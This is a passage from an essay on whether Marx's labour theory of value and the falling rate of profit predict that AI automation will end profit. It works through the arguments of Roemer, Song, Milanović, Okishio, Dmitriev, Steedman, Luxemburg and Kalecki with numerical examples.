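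Another objection, which does not depend on robots, is that we can measure the cost of everything in oil, corn or energy instead of labour, and so calculate a surplus of any of these. Wright concedes this. The economist John Roemer proved a general version, the generalised commodity exploitation theorem, in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982).

Basic inputs, such as labour, are those needed directly or indirectly to make everything else. A basic input is "exploited" if producing one unit of it uses up less than one unit of it, counting indirect uses. Roemer's theorem states that profits are positive if and only if every basic input, not just labour, is exploited in this sense.

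For example, suppose that an hour of work produces one unit of energy, and that baking a loaf takes an hour of work and one unit of energy. Workers earn a quarter of a loaf per hour. In four hours they can produce two units of energy and bake two loaves. They eat one loaf and their employer keeps the other.

A loaf takes two hours of labour to produce, so the quarter-loaf that a worker earns for an hour's work takes half an hour. The other half-hour is unpaid, which makes Marx's rate of exploitation 100%.

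We can do the same calculation in energy. A loaf takes one unit of energy to bake, plus the energy needed to produce the quarter-loaf that the baker eats. If x is the total, then x = 1 + x/4, so x is 4/3. The quarter-loaf that sustains an hour of work therefore takes a third of a unit to produce. Since an hour of work produces a unit of energy, each unit takes only a third of a unit to produce, and the rate of exploitation of energy is 200%.

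If the wage rises to half a loaf per hour, the workers eat both loaves and the employer's profit disappears. Supplying an hour of work now takes a full hour of work, and supplying a unit of energy takes a full unit of energy. Both rates of exploitation reach zero at the same wage, so we cannot tell from the existence of profit which input produced it.

Marxists can reply that only labour power has an owner who can resist. Nobody needs to bargain with a unit of energy or supervise it. An employer who has hired someone for the day still has to get them to work, and the quarter-loaf wage is set by a contest between the two rather than by the technical requirements of baking. Hagendorf (2008), in *The Labour Theory of Value*, instead singles out labour because it uses up part of a human life.

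These are good reasons to care more about the exploitation of workers than about the exploitation of energy. The first also helps explain the size of profits, but neither shows that labour is their only source. Roemer proposed defining exploitation by unequal ownership of productive assets instead. Much of Ross's argument still holds under that definition, since he traces profit to capitalists' control of the means of production.

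### Which forecasts about AI need the theory

The forecast that automation will destroy profit usually rests on the labour theory of value. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that almost wholly automated production must have a rate of profit at or near zero, and that this would doom capitalism because nobody would invest. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, reaches a similar result with a formal model and is explicit about the assumption behind it, which is that AGI transfers value but creates none. In Song's model, surplus value is

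s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L,

where L is the number of labour tasks, α is the share that AI has taken over, φ is the new value a worker adds per task and w is the wage per task. As α approaches 1, surplus value approaches zero, unless new kinds of work appear fast enough to replace the old.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and workers add £2 and earn £1 on each. Firms also use up £100 of equipment a year. Surplus value is £100 and capital is £200, so the rate of profit is 50% and the product sells for £300. If AI takes over 90 of the tasks at 50p each, capital falls to £155 and surplus value to £10, so the rate of profit is about 6% and the product is worth £165. On the mainstream account, firms using the same AI at the same cost would still earn whatever capital can earn elsewhere. Song's result comes from assuming that AI adds no surplus value, so it is not evidence for that assumption.

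*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes how AI companies outsource data cleaning to low-wage countries such as India and Venezuela. We can document this dependence on hidden labour, and object to the pay, without any theory of value. We need the labour theory of value only to claim that an AI company's profits must come from human workers, whether its own or somebody else's.

Job losses, lower wages or a rising capital share can be forecast without the labour theory of value, because these outcomes depend on what machines and people cost and what each can do.

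The claim that full automation would end capitalism can also be true by definition. Heteconomist argues that a fully mechanised economy would not be capitalist, because its surplus would consist of goods rather than value. It adds that such a society might still make people work for access to what they need and use authoritarian methods to direct production. By this definition, capitalism would be over even if a few families owned every robot and lived on what the robots made.

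## Whether full automation destroys profit

In his *Grundrisse* notebooks (1857–58), Marx called the falling rate of profit the most important law of modern political economy. Earlier economists had taken the fall for granted. According to *The declining rate of profit*, an article in the socialist journal *Links*, Adam Smith blamed competition, while Ricardo blamed the rising cost of labour as farmers moved on to poorer land. Marx blamed mechanisation, so his is the explanation that implies full automation would end profit.

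### Marx's arithmetic

Suppose the rate of exploitation (s/v) stays at 1 and the whole economy looks like the small firm with c = 50, v = 50 and s = 50. Its rate of profit, s/(c + v), is 50%. If mechanisation shifts the same £100 of capital to c = 90 and v = 10, surplus value falls to 10 and the rate of profit to 10%. At c = 99 and v = 1, the rate of profit is 1%.

Employers might offset this by raising the rate of exploitation (s/v). Robin Hirsch (2021), in *Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency*, set out Marx's argument as a short proof with four assumptions: c/v rises without limit, s/v does not, wages stay above zero, and capitalism cannot continue below some minimum rate of profit. Together these imply that capitalism cannot continue indefinitely, but Hirsch doubts the second assumption. A worker with very productive machines may still be paid only enough to live on, so s/v could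 rise without limit too.

Marxists can reply that surplus value itself has a limit. In Marx's theory, a year's work adds a fixed amount of new value, v + s, which is the most that employers can take. Even if they paid their workers nothing, the rate of profit could not exceed (v + s)/c, or living labour divided by constant capital. This ceiling is 100/50, or 200%, in the first case and 20/90, or 22%, in the second, where no increase in exploitation could therefore restore the original 50%. If constant capital keeps rising relative to living labour, the ceiling approaches zero, and the rate of profit must fall towards zero too.

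Hirsch notes that the four-step proof works equally well with ordinary prices. But the ceiling depends on the assumption that an hour of work adds the same value however good the equipment is. In prices, an hour of work with better machines can add more, so the ceiling need not fall.

### What could hold profit up

Marx called the law a tendency because other forces work against it. Links lists five: more intense exploitation, wages below the value of labour power, cheaper machines and materials, a larger population to hire from, and foreign trade. Links argues that several of these coincided after the Soviet Union collapsed and China opened its markets. By one estimate it cites, these changes doubled the labour force available to capitalists, from 1.46 to 2.93 billion people. Links says profit rates rose for about three decades.

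Most of these forces weaken as workers disappear, since an employer with no staff cannot raise profit by making people work harder or paying them less. Cheaper machines matter most for AI. If the same machines and materials cost two thirds less in the case with c = 90 and v = 10, constant capital falls to 30 and the rate of profit rises from 10% to 25%. If they cost nine tenths less, the rate of profit reaches 53%, which is higher than before mechanisation.

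Profit therefore depends on whether equipment per worker grows faster than the price of equipment falls. Links insists that neither change has to outpace the other. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that cheaper machines must always keep profit from falling, but it also means that Marx's law does not follow from mechanisation alone.

### Song's path to zero profit

Song's model, published in June 2026, traces how the rate of profit might fall over time. It separates the share of tasks that AI could do from the share that firms have given it. In the model, AI's abilities grow exponentially, which raises the share it could do towards 100% and lowers the cost of replacing a worker. Firms close the gap between the two shares slowly while AI costs more than the wage, and much faster once it costs less.

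As before, α is the share of tasks that firms have automated, L is the number of tasks and w is the wage per task. With e as the rate of exploitation, surplus value is ew(1 − α)L, and the rate of profit is

r = ew(1 − α)L / [c₀ + mαL + w(1 − α)L].

The denominator is the sum of the old machines and buildings (c₀), the AI at a cost of m per task, and the remaining wages. As α approaches 1, the numerator approaches zero while c₀ stays constant, so the rate of profit approaches zero.

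Song ran the model with illustrative numbers, including a rate of exploitation of 120% and 1% growth in tasks per period:

| Period | Tasks AI could do | Tasks firms have automated | Living labour | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 100 | 86% |
| 26 | 79% | 0.2% | 130 | 92% |
| 31 | 90% | 16% | 114 | 78% |
| 35 | 96% | 65% | 50 | 44% |
| 40 | 99% | 88% | 18 | 25% |
| 49 | almost 100% | 99% | 1.6 | 5% |
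| 59 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.3% |

For the first 26 periods, AI's abilities improve enormously but firms hardly use it, and profit rises because the number of tasks is growing. AI becomes as cheap as a worker in period 31. Within 18 periods, firms have automated 99% of tasks, about nine periods after AI became able to do them. High profits early in the process are therefore not evidence against the model.

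New kinds of work could in principle prevent the collapse, but they become less effective as automation proceeds. Living labour shrinks whenever firms automate the remaining tasks at a faster proportional rate than new ones appear. Once AI does 88% of tasks, firms need to automate only another 0.12 percentage points per period to offset 1% growth in the number of tasks.

Song's result depends on the assumptions that AI creates no new value and that the old equipment, c₀, keeps a fixed value of 40. By period 59, AI costs almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining capital is this old equipment. If its value had shrunk in proportion to living labour, the rate of profit would be about 86%, the same as at the start. Marx valued a machine at the labour currently needed to replace it, so in his own terms c₀ should shrink as machine-building is automated.

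### A human sector alongside the machines

The economist Branko Milanović accepts that a wholly automated economy would make no profit, but thinks AI could raise profits if some work stays human. In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), he divides the economy into two sectors. One uses hardly any labour, and the other provides services that people do better than AI or that customers prefer people to do, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking and the best teaching. He doubts, for example, that audiences would value an AI-generated ice-skater as much as a human one.

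Milanović gives no figures, but a simple example shows how his argument works. Suppose both sectors use up all their capital within the year:

| Sector | c | v | s | Value | Profit at the average rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 72 | 972 |
| Human | 20 | 80 | 80 | 180 | 8 | 108 |
| Both | 920 | 80 | 80 | 1,080 | 80 | 1,080 |

As in Heteconomist's table, capital moves until both sectors earn the average rate of profit, which here is 80/1,000, or 8%. The automated sector ends up with 72 of the 80 units of profit, although it employs nobody.

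The automated sector's profit therefore depends on the size of the human sector:

| Human sector | Surplus value | Average rate of profit | Automated sector's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 160 | 14.5% | 131 |
| As above | 80 | 8% | 72 |
| Half as large | 40 | 4.2% | 38 |
| One tenth as large | 8 | 0.9% | 8 |
| Gone | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Milanović concludes that capitalism can survive AI only if labour-intensive work grows alongside it or governments redistribute income on a huge scale. He also reaches this conclusion through a separate argument about missing demand. His example of labour-intensive work, like the relational sector that Imas describes, consists of work that customers want people to do. In Imas's account, spending on this work raises labour's share at the expense of machine owners, whereas Milanović argues that machine owners depend on it for their profit.

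Milanović has also argued that the rate of profit can collapse even if one doesn't assume the labour theory of value. *Robots and capitalism*, by the Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2016), quotes his example of a country with thousands of robots that last only a year. Output is $500,000 per person, but $450,000 of it goes on replacing the robots. Milanović notes that a mainstream model gives the same fall in the rate of profit if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, because each extra machine is worth less when there are few workers to use it.

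This argument holds for an economy in which machines still need people. But once machines are perfect substitutes for workers, adding more of them no longer lowers the return on capital. So the mainstream mechanism could push profit to zero during partial automation, but it stops working at full automation, when Marx's theory predicts that profit will vanish.

### Okishio's theorem

Milanović's mainstream version is about adding more machines of the same kind, but Marx was mainly concerned with new methods of production. The best-known objection on that point is a theorem that the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio published in 1961. It assumes that real wages stay the same and that firms adopt a new technique only if it cuts their costs at current prices. Under these conditions, once competition has equalised profit rates again, the general rate cannot be lower than it was before.

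Mori (2010), in *Charasoff and Dmitriev*, traces the idea to a 1901 counterexample by Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky and a 1907 proof by Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. Georg von Charasoff's 1910 argument is the easiest to follow. At the old prices, the industry with the new technique earns more than the old general rate of profit, and every other industry earns the same as before. Charasoff argued that the new general rate must lie between the lowest and highest of these rates. The lowest is the old general rate, so the new one cannot fall below it.

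We can see this in an economy that produces only corn and uses it as seed, as fodder for horses and as wages. Farmers discover that they can bring in the same harvest with more horses and fewer people:

| | Old method | New method, same hourly wage | New method, hourly wage 3.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and fodder (bushels) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Hours of work | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wages (bushels) | 50 | 10 | 35 |
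| Harvest (bushels) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Profit (bushels) | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| Organic composition, c/v | 1 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Rate of exploitation, s/v | 100% | 600% | 100% |
| Rate of profit | 50% | 67% | 30% |

There is only one good, so the ratios are the same whether we measure them in corn or in labour time. The organic composition rises eightfold in the second column, as Marx expected, but the rate of profit rises too. Corn now takes less labour to produce, so each worker produces the same real wage in a smaller part of the day.

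The ceiling on the rate of profit falls from 200% to 88%. But if real wages are fixed and farmers adopt only methods that cut costs, each new method yields at least the old rate of profit, so the ceiling can never drop below that rate. The arithmetic in the argument about unpaid workers is correct, but under these conditions competition does not push the ceiling low enough to reduce the rate of profit.

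One Marxist reply is that real wages do not stay fixed. In the third column, workers receive the same share of new output as before, as Marx assumes when he holds s/v at 1. The hourly wage then rises 3.5-fold, and the rate of profit falls to 30%. Real wages have risen greatly since Marx's time, so history gives the reply some support. But in this case higher wages cause the fall in the rate of profit, which the new method alone would have raised. It is also hard to see why wages would rise so much if AI had put most people out of work.

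Links instead objects that Okishio merely assumes that machines always get cheaper by more than their quantity increases. The corn example shows that this objection is mistaken. Seed and fodder per hour of work rise eightfold, while the labour needed to produce a bushel falls from one hour to about 0.29 hours. The labour value of constant capital per hour of work therefore increases from 0.5 to 1.14, and profit still rises.

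Andrew Kliman, an American Marxist, and others reply that firms buy their inputs before a new method has lowered prices and sell their output afterwards. Farmers who spend 90 bushels when each is worth an hour of labour have advanced 90 hours. The harvest is worth 100 hours, of which 80 are passed on from seed and fodder and 20 are new work, so the surplus is 10 hours and the rate of profit is 11%.

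This describes a real but temporary loss, like that of buying expensive chips just before better ones come out. If farmers keep using the same method, the rate rises to 22% in the second year and eventually returns to 67%. Profit would stay low only if prices kept falling quickly. Even in the first year, the farmers end up with 60 bushels more than they laid out.

### Profit without any labour

Unlike Okishio's theorem, Dmitriev's 1898 argument is about an economy with no workers. Suppose a robot produces 1.2 new robots in a year and then wears out. If a robot's price is p, its owner starts the year with p and ends it with 1.2p, a profit of 20%. If a robot's labour value is x, the total labour value of the 1.2 new robots equals that of the old robot plus any labour people added, which is none. So 1.2x = x, and x must be zero.

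Anything else that these robots make without human help also has a labour value of zero. Constant capital (c), variable capital (v) and surplus value (s) are then all zero, so Marx's formula for the rate of profit, s/(c + v), gives 0/0, which is undefined. Song and Milanović reach a rate of zero only because they keep the value of constant capital positive after removing the labour that produced it.

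Mori notes that Dmitriev's case contradicts what economists now call the fundamental Marxian theorem, which states that profit is positive if and only if workers perform surplus labour. The theorem holds if we can trace every product back through its inputs to a stage that used labour alone, but there is no such stage when robots make robots.

The labour theory of value may still describe today's prices fairly well. Renaud and Cockshott (2016) say in *Humans, Robots and Values* that labour predicts actual prices much better than oil, steel or energy does. But this evidence comes from economies where people do much of the work. In Dmitriev's fully automated economy, every good has a labour value of zero, so the theory cannot explain why one costs more than another.

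Marxists debated a version of this argument in the 1980s, when industrial robots were spreading. In *Late Capitalism*, the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel had called full automation capitalism's "absolute inner limit", because it would leave no surplus value. Tessa Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* (1984) agreed with him about full automation but argued that capitalism could go a long way towards it.

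Morris-Suzuki thought that robots had separated skill from the worker. A spray painter guides a robot's arm through a job once, and from then on the company owns the skill as software and can use it without the painter. Surplus value therefore comes mainly from the work of designing software and new products rather than from making goods. Software never wears out, so the labour that went into it is spread over ever more goods, and once rivals have the same technique, the value this labour adds to each one dwindles to nothing. Companies therefore have to keep inventing, in what Morris-Suzuki called a "perpetual innovation economy".

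Japan's experience seemed to support this. The country had about 3,000 robots in 1978 and over 19,000 in 1982, but its companies' profit rate stayed between 5% and 6%, and manufacturing employment rose by about 3% between the mid-1970s and 1982. Morris-Suzuki admitted that the robots might have been too new or too few to have an effect. She also expected machines to take over innovation gradually, so that Mandel's limit would recede without disappearing. On this view, the AI agents that now do part of OpenAI's research are reducing the last large source of surplus value.

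Ian Steedman (1985) replied in an article with the same title that a fully automated economy could be perfectly profitable. His example has three industries:

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |

The economy uses up all its software and hardware every year and replaces them exactly, so its net product is one unit of the consumption good. Let r be the rate of profit, w the wage, and pₛ and pₕ the prices of software and hardware in units of the consumption good. In each industry, sales must cover inputs, profit on those inputs and any wages:

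- Software: (pₛ + pₕ)(1 + r) + wL = 5pₛ
- Hardware: (3pₛ + 5pₕ)(1 + r) = 8pₕ
- Consumption: (pₛ + 2pₕ)(1 + r) = 1

Steedman first set L at 1 and w at 0.5 to represent Morris-Suzuki's world of automated factories and human programmers. Workers receive half the net product, surplus value is 0.5 and the rate of profit is 13.3%. He then automated the programmers by setting L at 0. Surplus value disappears, but the rate of profit rises to 31.7% because the owners now receive the whole net product. Steedman concluded that full automation reveals the inner limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

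The numbers solve the three equations, so positive profit is consistent with zero labour. They do not show who would buy the consumption good or whether the owners would keep trading with each other.

In a 1998 email discussion, the Marxist philosopher Chris Arthur accepted Steedman's numbers but called the owners' income "quasi rent" instead of profit. He granted that people could build more automated factories but not more land, and that owners would share the surplus according to how much capital they had tied up and for how long. An investor would therefore find it hard to distinguish this income from profit.

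Roberts, like Heteconomist, thinks that a robot economy would no longer be capitalist. He compares it to ancient Rome, where aristocrats lived off their slaves and did not need to run businesses for profit. He thinks robots that make robots would provide everything at no cost, so their owners could just consume. In a later article, Roberts (2018) applied this to Dmitriev's economy and added that falling profitability would cause worse crises long before such an economy was reached.

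But the objection to Ross's self-copying robot applies here too, since nothing the robot makes is free until owners have all the robots they want. Roberts also still needs to answer Okishio about the crises along the way, since firms move toward full automation by adopting techniques that cut their costs.

The rate of profit in a robot economy could instead fall for Ricardo's reason, the scarcity of good land. Suppose that on the best sites, which have cheap power and good access to minerals, one robot can become 1.2 robots in a year. Once those sites are full, owners must use sites where one robot becomes only 1.05. Robot owners will compete for the better sites until landowners can charge the difference as rent, and the rate of profit will be 5% everywhere. This argument doesn't require the labour theory of value. The fall in profit depends on how soon land, energy and materials become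 scarce, and it shifts income from robot owners to landowners.

### Measured profit rates

The historical evidence is mixed. Allen found that the rate of profit in Britain doubled as industry mechanised and then stayed roughly level until 1914. In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, Deepankar Basu and colleagues estimated that the world rate fell strongly until 1980 and only slightly after that. They attributed the decline mainly to a fall in output per unit of capital, as Marx's theory predicts. A mainstream economist would also expect it if capital had grown faster than the workforce and σ was below 1.

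Marxists disagree about these figures too. Links objects that the estimates show American profits slumping between 2001 and 2008, which it describes as one of capitalism's strongest periods. It argues that official statistics overstate the value of fixed capital, putting it at five to seven times the book value in American tax records. If capital worth $20 were recorded as $100, a profit of $10 would appear as a 10% return instead of 50%. If the size of the error changed over time, a rising rate of profit could also appear to be falling.

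Even an agreed data series for the rate of profit would be hard to use as a test of Marx's law. His followers can cite a falling rate as evidence for the law and a rising rate as evidence of the counteracting influences. To test the law, they would have to say in advance whether the falling tendency or the counteracting influences would prevail, and over what period. Hirsch similarly argues that the longer capitalism lasts, the more awkward it becomes to hold that it cannot last long.

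The record share of American income that went to corporate profits in the third quarter of 2026 also leaves the question open, because the rate of profit, which is profit divided by capital, can fall while profits' share of income rises. If profits rise from 30% to 40% of output while capital rises from three to five times annual output, the rate of profit falls from 10% to 8%. Heavy spending on data centres could have this effect.

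The profits of individual AI companies are an even weaker test. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a net profit of about $73 billion on sales of about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, while OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024. A mainstream economist would explain Nvidia's profit by its lead over its rivals and the shortage of chips. A Marxist could accept that explanation and add that the money is surplus value from workers elsewhere. OpenAI's loss is consistent with falling profitability, but also with a young company spending ahead of its revenue.

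## Who buys the output when wages disappear

Steedman's fully automated economy is profitable only if somebody buys its output. According to a popular argument, nobody would. Each firm automates to save on wages, but workers spend those wages on other firms' goods. Once every firm has automated, people without wages cannot buy, unsold goods pile up and capitalism collapses. Unlike the prediction of a falling rate of profit, this one does not depend on the labour theory of value.

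Milanović thinks mainstream economics also implies that the rate of profit falls to zero if production employs nobody. Wages would then be close to zero, he argues, and it is unclear who could buy the "bonanza of new production", so profit would fall for lack of demand. However, the standard mainstream growth model assumes that firms invest whatever people save, so demand never falls short. Milanović therefore needs a further premise, usually associated with John Maynard Keynes, that people may try to save more than firms want to invest.

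The popular argument also mixes up three questions: whether an economy without wages could sell its output year after year, whether a rapid move towards one could cause a slump, and whether people who own no capital could live in it.

### Marx and Luxemburg on finding buyers

In volume III of *Capital*, Marx argued that employers who have got unpaid work out of their workers still have to sell the product, and that the conditions for extracting the work and for selling the product "are not identical". Society's productive power limits how much unpaid work employers can extract. Sales depend on whether industries produce in the right proportions and on what people can afford, and Marx thought capitalism kept most people's consumption close to a minimum. Employers restrict consumption further by reinvesting their profits, so output tends to outgrow the market.

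Marx did not conclude that the shortage of buyers would be permanent. He called crises "momentary and forcible solutions" that restore the balance for a time. *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), by the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, quotes Marx's remark that "Permanent crises do not exist."

The Polish-German revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg argued in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that a purely capitalist society could never sell everything it produced. In *Anti-Critique*, a reply to her critics, she imagined a year's output stacked in a pile. Part of it replaces worn-out machines and used materials, and part feeds and clothes workers and owners. The rest is the surplus that owners want to reinvest. Workers cannot buy it, because they have already spent their wages. If owners consumed it, they would have nothing to reinvest. Officials, clergy and artists cannot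 supply the missing demand either, because their money comes from workers or owners.

Luxemburg considered whether owners could buy the remainder from one another to expand production. But they would then have even more to sell the next year, and she dismissed this as a "roundabout that revolves around itself in empty space". She concluded that capitalism needs buyers outside it, such as the peasants in Europe and India who bought English cotton, and that accumulation would become impossible once capitalism had absorbed the whole world.

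Luxemburg's argument does not support the popular one, because her problem concerns reinvested profits, not lost wages. If she was right, capitalism would run out of buyers even if every worker had a job. She also gave no good reason why owners could not keep buying from one another. She objected that they would be paying with their own money and so could not get richer as a class. But Marx had shown in volume II of *Capital* that money owners spend on each other's goods comes back to them, so if they spend it on new machines, they end up with the same money and more machines.

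### Machines that make machines

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919), who worked in Russia and Ukraine, accepted this circular production. When a machine replaces a worker, he argued, demand for the worker's food falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises. In a passage that Bukharin quotes, he supposed that machines had replaced "every worker except one". That worker would run all the machinery, which would produce new machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists preferred to accumulate, they could use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out.

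We can check this with Marx's division of the economy into two departments. Department I makes producer goods, such as machines and materials, and Department II makes consumer goods. In Marx's example, Department I produces goods worth 6,000 and Department II goods worth 3,000. Wages and profits are 1,500 each, and owners consume all their profits. The other two columns below apply his method to an economy that hardly pays wages:

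| | Marx's example | Machines replace nearly all workers | The same economy, but owners invest two thirds of their profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer goods made | 6,000 | 9,000 | 10,980 |
| Firms buy to replace what they used up | 6,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Firms buy to expand | 0 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Consumer goods made | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,020 |
| Workers buy | 1,500 | 20 | 20 |
| Owners buy | 1,500 | 2,980 | 1,000 |
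| Unsold goods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit | 1,500 | 2,980 | 2,980 |

In the second and third columns, firms spend 75% of their revenue on equipment and materials, up from 67% in Marx's example. The figures are sums of money at market prices, so they do not depend on the claim that profit comes from labour.

Marx's condition for balance is that the wages and profits earned in Department I equal the value of the producer goods that Department II uses up. The two departments trade with each other because Department I's workers and owners need consumer goods and Department II needs machines and materials. Both sums are 2,000 in Marx's example and 2,250 in the second column. The condition does not require wages to be any particular size.

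Tugan-Baranovsky's fellow socialists thought this was absurd. Luxemburg mocked it as an arithmetical exercise that could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted. She also quoted the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that hundreds of firms making rails, engines and raw cotton may contribute to a single shirt. He inferred that producer goods are only stages on the way to something people consume. Bukharin agreed, and compared producing coal and iron only to produce more coal and iron to paying the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day.

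Bukharin also objected that mines would have to hire more workers to supply the extra coal and oil, and these workers would buy more consumer goods. This objection was stronger in 1925 than it would be under full automation. If machines also dig the coal, this source of demand disappears, but Tugan-Baranovsky's economy does not depend on it.

Whether production for its own sake is absurd depends on what owners want. In his June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel observed that most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is stock in Meta. Zuckerberg could have the company pay dividends and spend the money, but he prefers to have it build more data centres. Patel also cited Elon Musk, who talks of building mass drivers on the moon to launch cargo. A few people with such ambitions and enough money could sustain demand for the output of Department I, which makes the means of production, for a long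 time.

Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, argues that history has proved Tugan-Baranovsky right. He cites Japan before the Second World War, Brazil between 1930 and 1980, and later South Korea and China, where state-directed investment created markets despite great inequality. These cases are good evidence that investment can lead growth. But all four countries employed millions of workers who spent their wages, so the cases do not show that investment can replace wage spending altogether.

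### Profits and what owners spend

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out how much owners would have to spend. He assumed a closed economy without a government, in which workers spend everything they earn. The derivation in Heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* starts from two ways of adding up national income, Y. It equals spending by workers (C_w), owners' consumption (C_p) and investment (I), and it also equals wages (W) plus profits (P):

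- Y = C_w + C_p + I
- Y = W + P

Since workers spend all their wages, C_w = W, and therefore

P = C_p + I.

In accounting terms, profits equal owners' consumption plus investment. Kalecki added that owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to receive, so their spending determines their profits.

If wages are zero, the equation still holds, and profits make up all of national income. A reader of Milanović's essay made this point in a reply, arguing that after an initial shock the economy could settle down with capitalists as its only consumers. For the rate of profit to reach zero, as Milanović expects, capitalists would have to stop both consuming and adding to their capital.

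But the equation does not guarantee that owners spend enough to buy everything the economy can produce. In Marx's example, owners spend 1,500 and workers spend the other 1,500. If wages fall to almost nothing and owners still spend 1,500, total income falls by about half and profits stay at 1,500, so owners as a class gain nothing from eliminating nearly all their wage costs. To keep all the machines running, they would have to roughly double their spending, to 2,980.

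Capitalists are unlikely to buy the output through consumption alone. Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, assumed that capitalists consume a fixed amount plus a small fraction of their profits. Suppose the fixed amount is 1,200 and the fraction is one fifth. At profits of 1,500, capitalists consume 1,500, as in Marx's example. At profits of 2,980, they consume only about 1,800, so they must invest nearly 1,200 to buy the rest of the output.

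Investment solves the problem for one year but makes it larger in the next. In the last column of the table, firms add 1,980 to the 9,000 of equipment and materials they use each year, which raises the economy's capacity by 22%. Owners must then spend about 3,640 instead of 2,980 to keep everything running. If they spend no more than before, nearly a fifth of the machines stand idle, and owners have less reason to buy new ones. So an economy without wages can sell all its output, but only if its owners keep finding things they want to consume or build.

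### Whether demand could collapse

In 2026, a widely read scenario from the research firm Citrini predicted that AI would cause a recession because white-collar workers would lose the salaries they spend. Imas wrote an essay on what it would take for the economy to shrink this way, and he explained his answer to Patel. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of technology companies. Output would fall only if those owners reached a point where they wanted to buy nothing more and also left the money uninvested. Getting a little less satisfaction from each extra purchase would not be enough.

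Trammell first thought the essay was pointless because these conditions were so implausible, and Imas replied that their implausibility was the point. Patel added that it would be strange for people who had just acquired human-level AI to stop building data centres to run it on. Imas also expects some self-correction, because if owners have all the capital they want, the return on investing falls, which gives them a reason to consume more.

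These are good reasons to doubt a permanent collapse, but weaker reasons to doubt a slump lasting a few years. Spending can fall short if owners delay it, even when they still want more. A worker who loses a salary cuts back almost at once, while a company may need years to plan and build a power station. Low returns may also lead owners to hold on to their money until prospects improve instead of consuming more.

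Imas contrasts AI with the Great Depression, when, he says, the technological frontier did not expand. But better technology lets the economy produce more, and someone has to buy the extra output, so it prevents a slump only if it also makes owners want to spend more. Imas accepts that fast automation could put many people out of work and leave them unable to find new jobs quickly.

What people buy matters as well as how much they spend. *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (Kalecki, 1968) gives another version of the argument, in which goods for workers form a separate department. Firms in this department get back the wages they pay when their own workers buy the department's goods, so their profits equal the wages paid in the rest of the economy. If those wages disappear, so do the profits of supermarkets and budget airlines, however much owners spend on data centres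 and yachts. Supermarkets cannot easily switch to building yachts, and their failure hurts their landlords and banks. Tugan-Baranovsky blamed crises on such mismatches between what is produced and what is bought, so even his theory allows for a severe slump.

Spending on new machines supports demand in the meantime. In the table, producer-goods output has to grow from 6,000 to 9,000 before machines can replace nearly all the workers, and somebody has to pay for that expansion. Spending on data centres supports demand in the same way in the current AI boom. The risk of a slump may therefore be greatest once firms have built most of the capacity they want, or if AI can replace workers without much new equipment.

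Governments can also step in. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency and bring a quick response, as Covid did. He worries more about gradual change. Telephone companies automated their operators' work between about 1920 and 1940, and the operators mostly moved into worse-paid jobs. A decline this slow gives owners' spending time to replace workers' spending, but it may never look urgent enough for governments to act.

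### People without wages or capital

Even if the economy avoids a slump, people without capital may be unable to support themselves. In the second column of the table, firms sell every consumer good, but owners buy more than 99% of them. Some people could earn a living providing services that owners prefer to buy from a person, but firms would sell their output whether or not there were enough of these jobs.

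Heteconomist suggests that governments could maintain demand in a highly mechanised economy by paying a basic income or by employing people in work outside the market. Whether owners would lose money depends on whether machines are standing idle. Suppose owners are spending only 1,500 when the economy could sell twice as much. The government then taxes their profits by 500 and gives the money to people without work, who spend it. If owners keep spending 1,500, their profits before tax rise to 2,000, so as a group they still have 1,500 after tax.

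No single company has a reason to give people money to buy its output, because they would spend most of it elsewhere. And once owners are buying everything the machines can produce, giving other people goods worth 500 means owners must consume or invest 500 less. Owners might still agree to this out of generosity or fear, but they would not need the recipients as customers.

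## Concentration of ownership and the borrowing behind the AI boom

In an economy without wages, what people can buy depends on what they own. Marx expected fewer people to own more of the capital as industry mechanised. In chapter 25 of *Capital* volume I, he described two ways this could happen. In concentration, each capital grows as its owner reinvests the profits. In centralisation, large capitals absorb small ones, which Marx called "expropriation of capitalist by capitalist".

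Suppose an industry consists of ten firms with £100 of capital each. If every firm reinvests a profit of 10%, each has £110 and still owns a tenth of the industry. If one firm takes over four of its rivals instead, it owns half the industry, although total capital is still £1,000.

Marx thought concentration was slow, because individual capitals cannot on average grow faster than society's wealth. New firms also keep appearing, and rich families divide their fortunes among their heirs. Centralisation only redistributes capital that already exists, so it can happen much faster, and in principle it could continue until one company owned everything.

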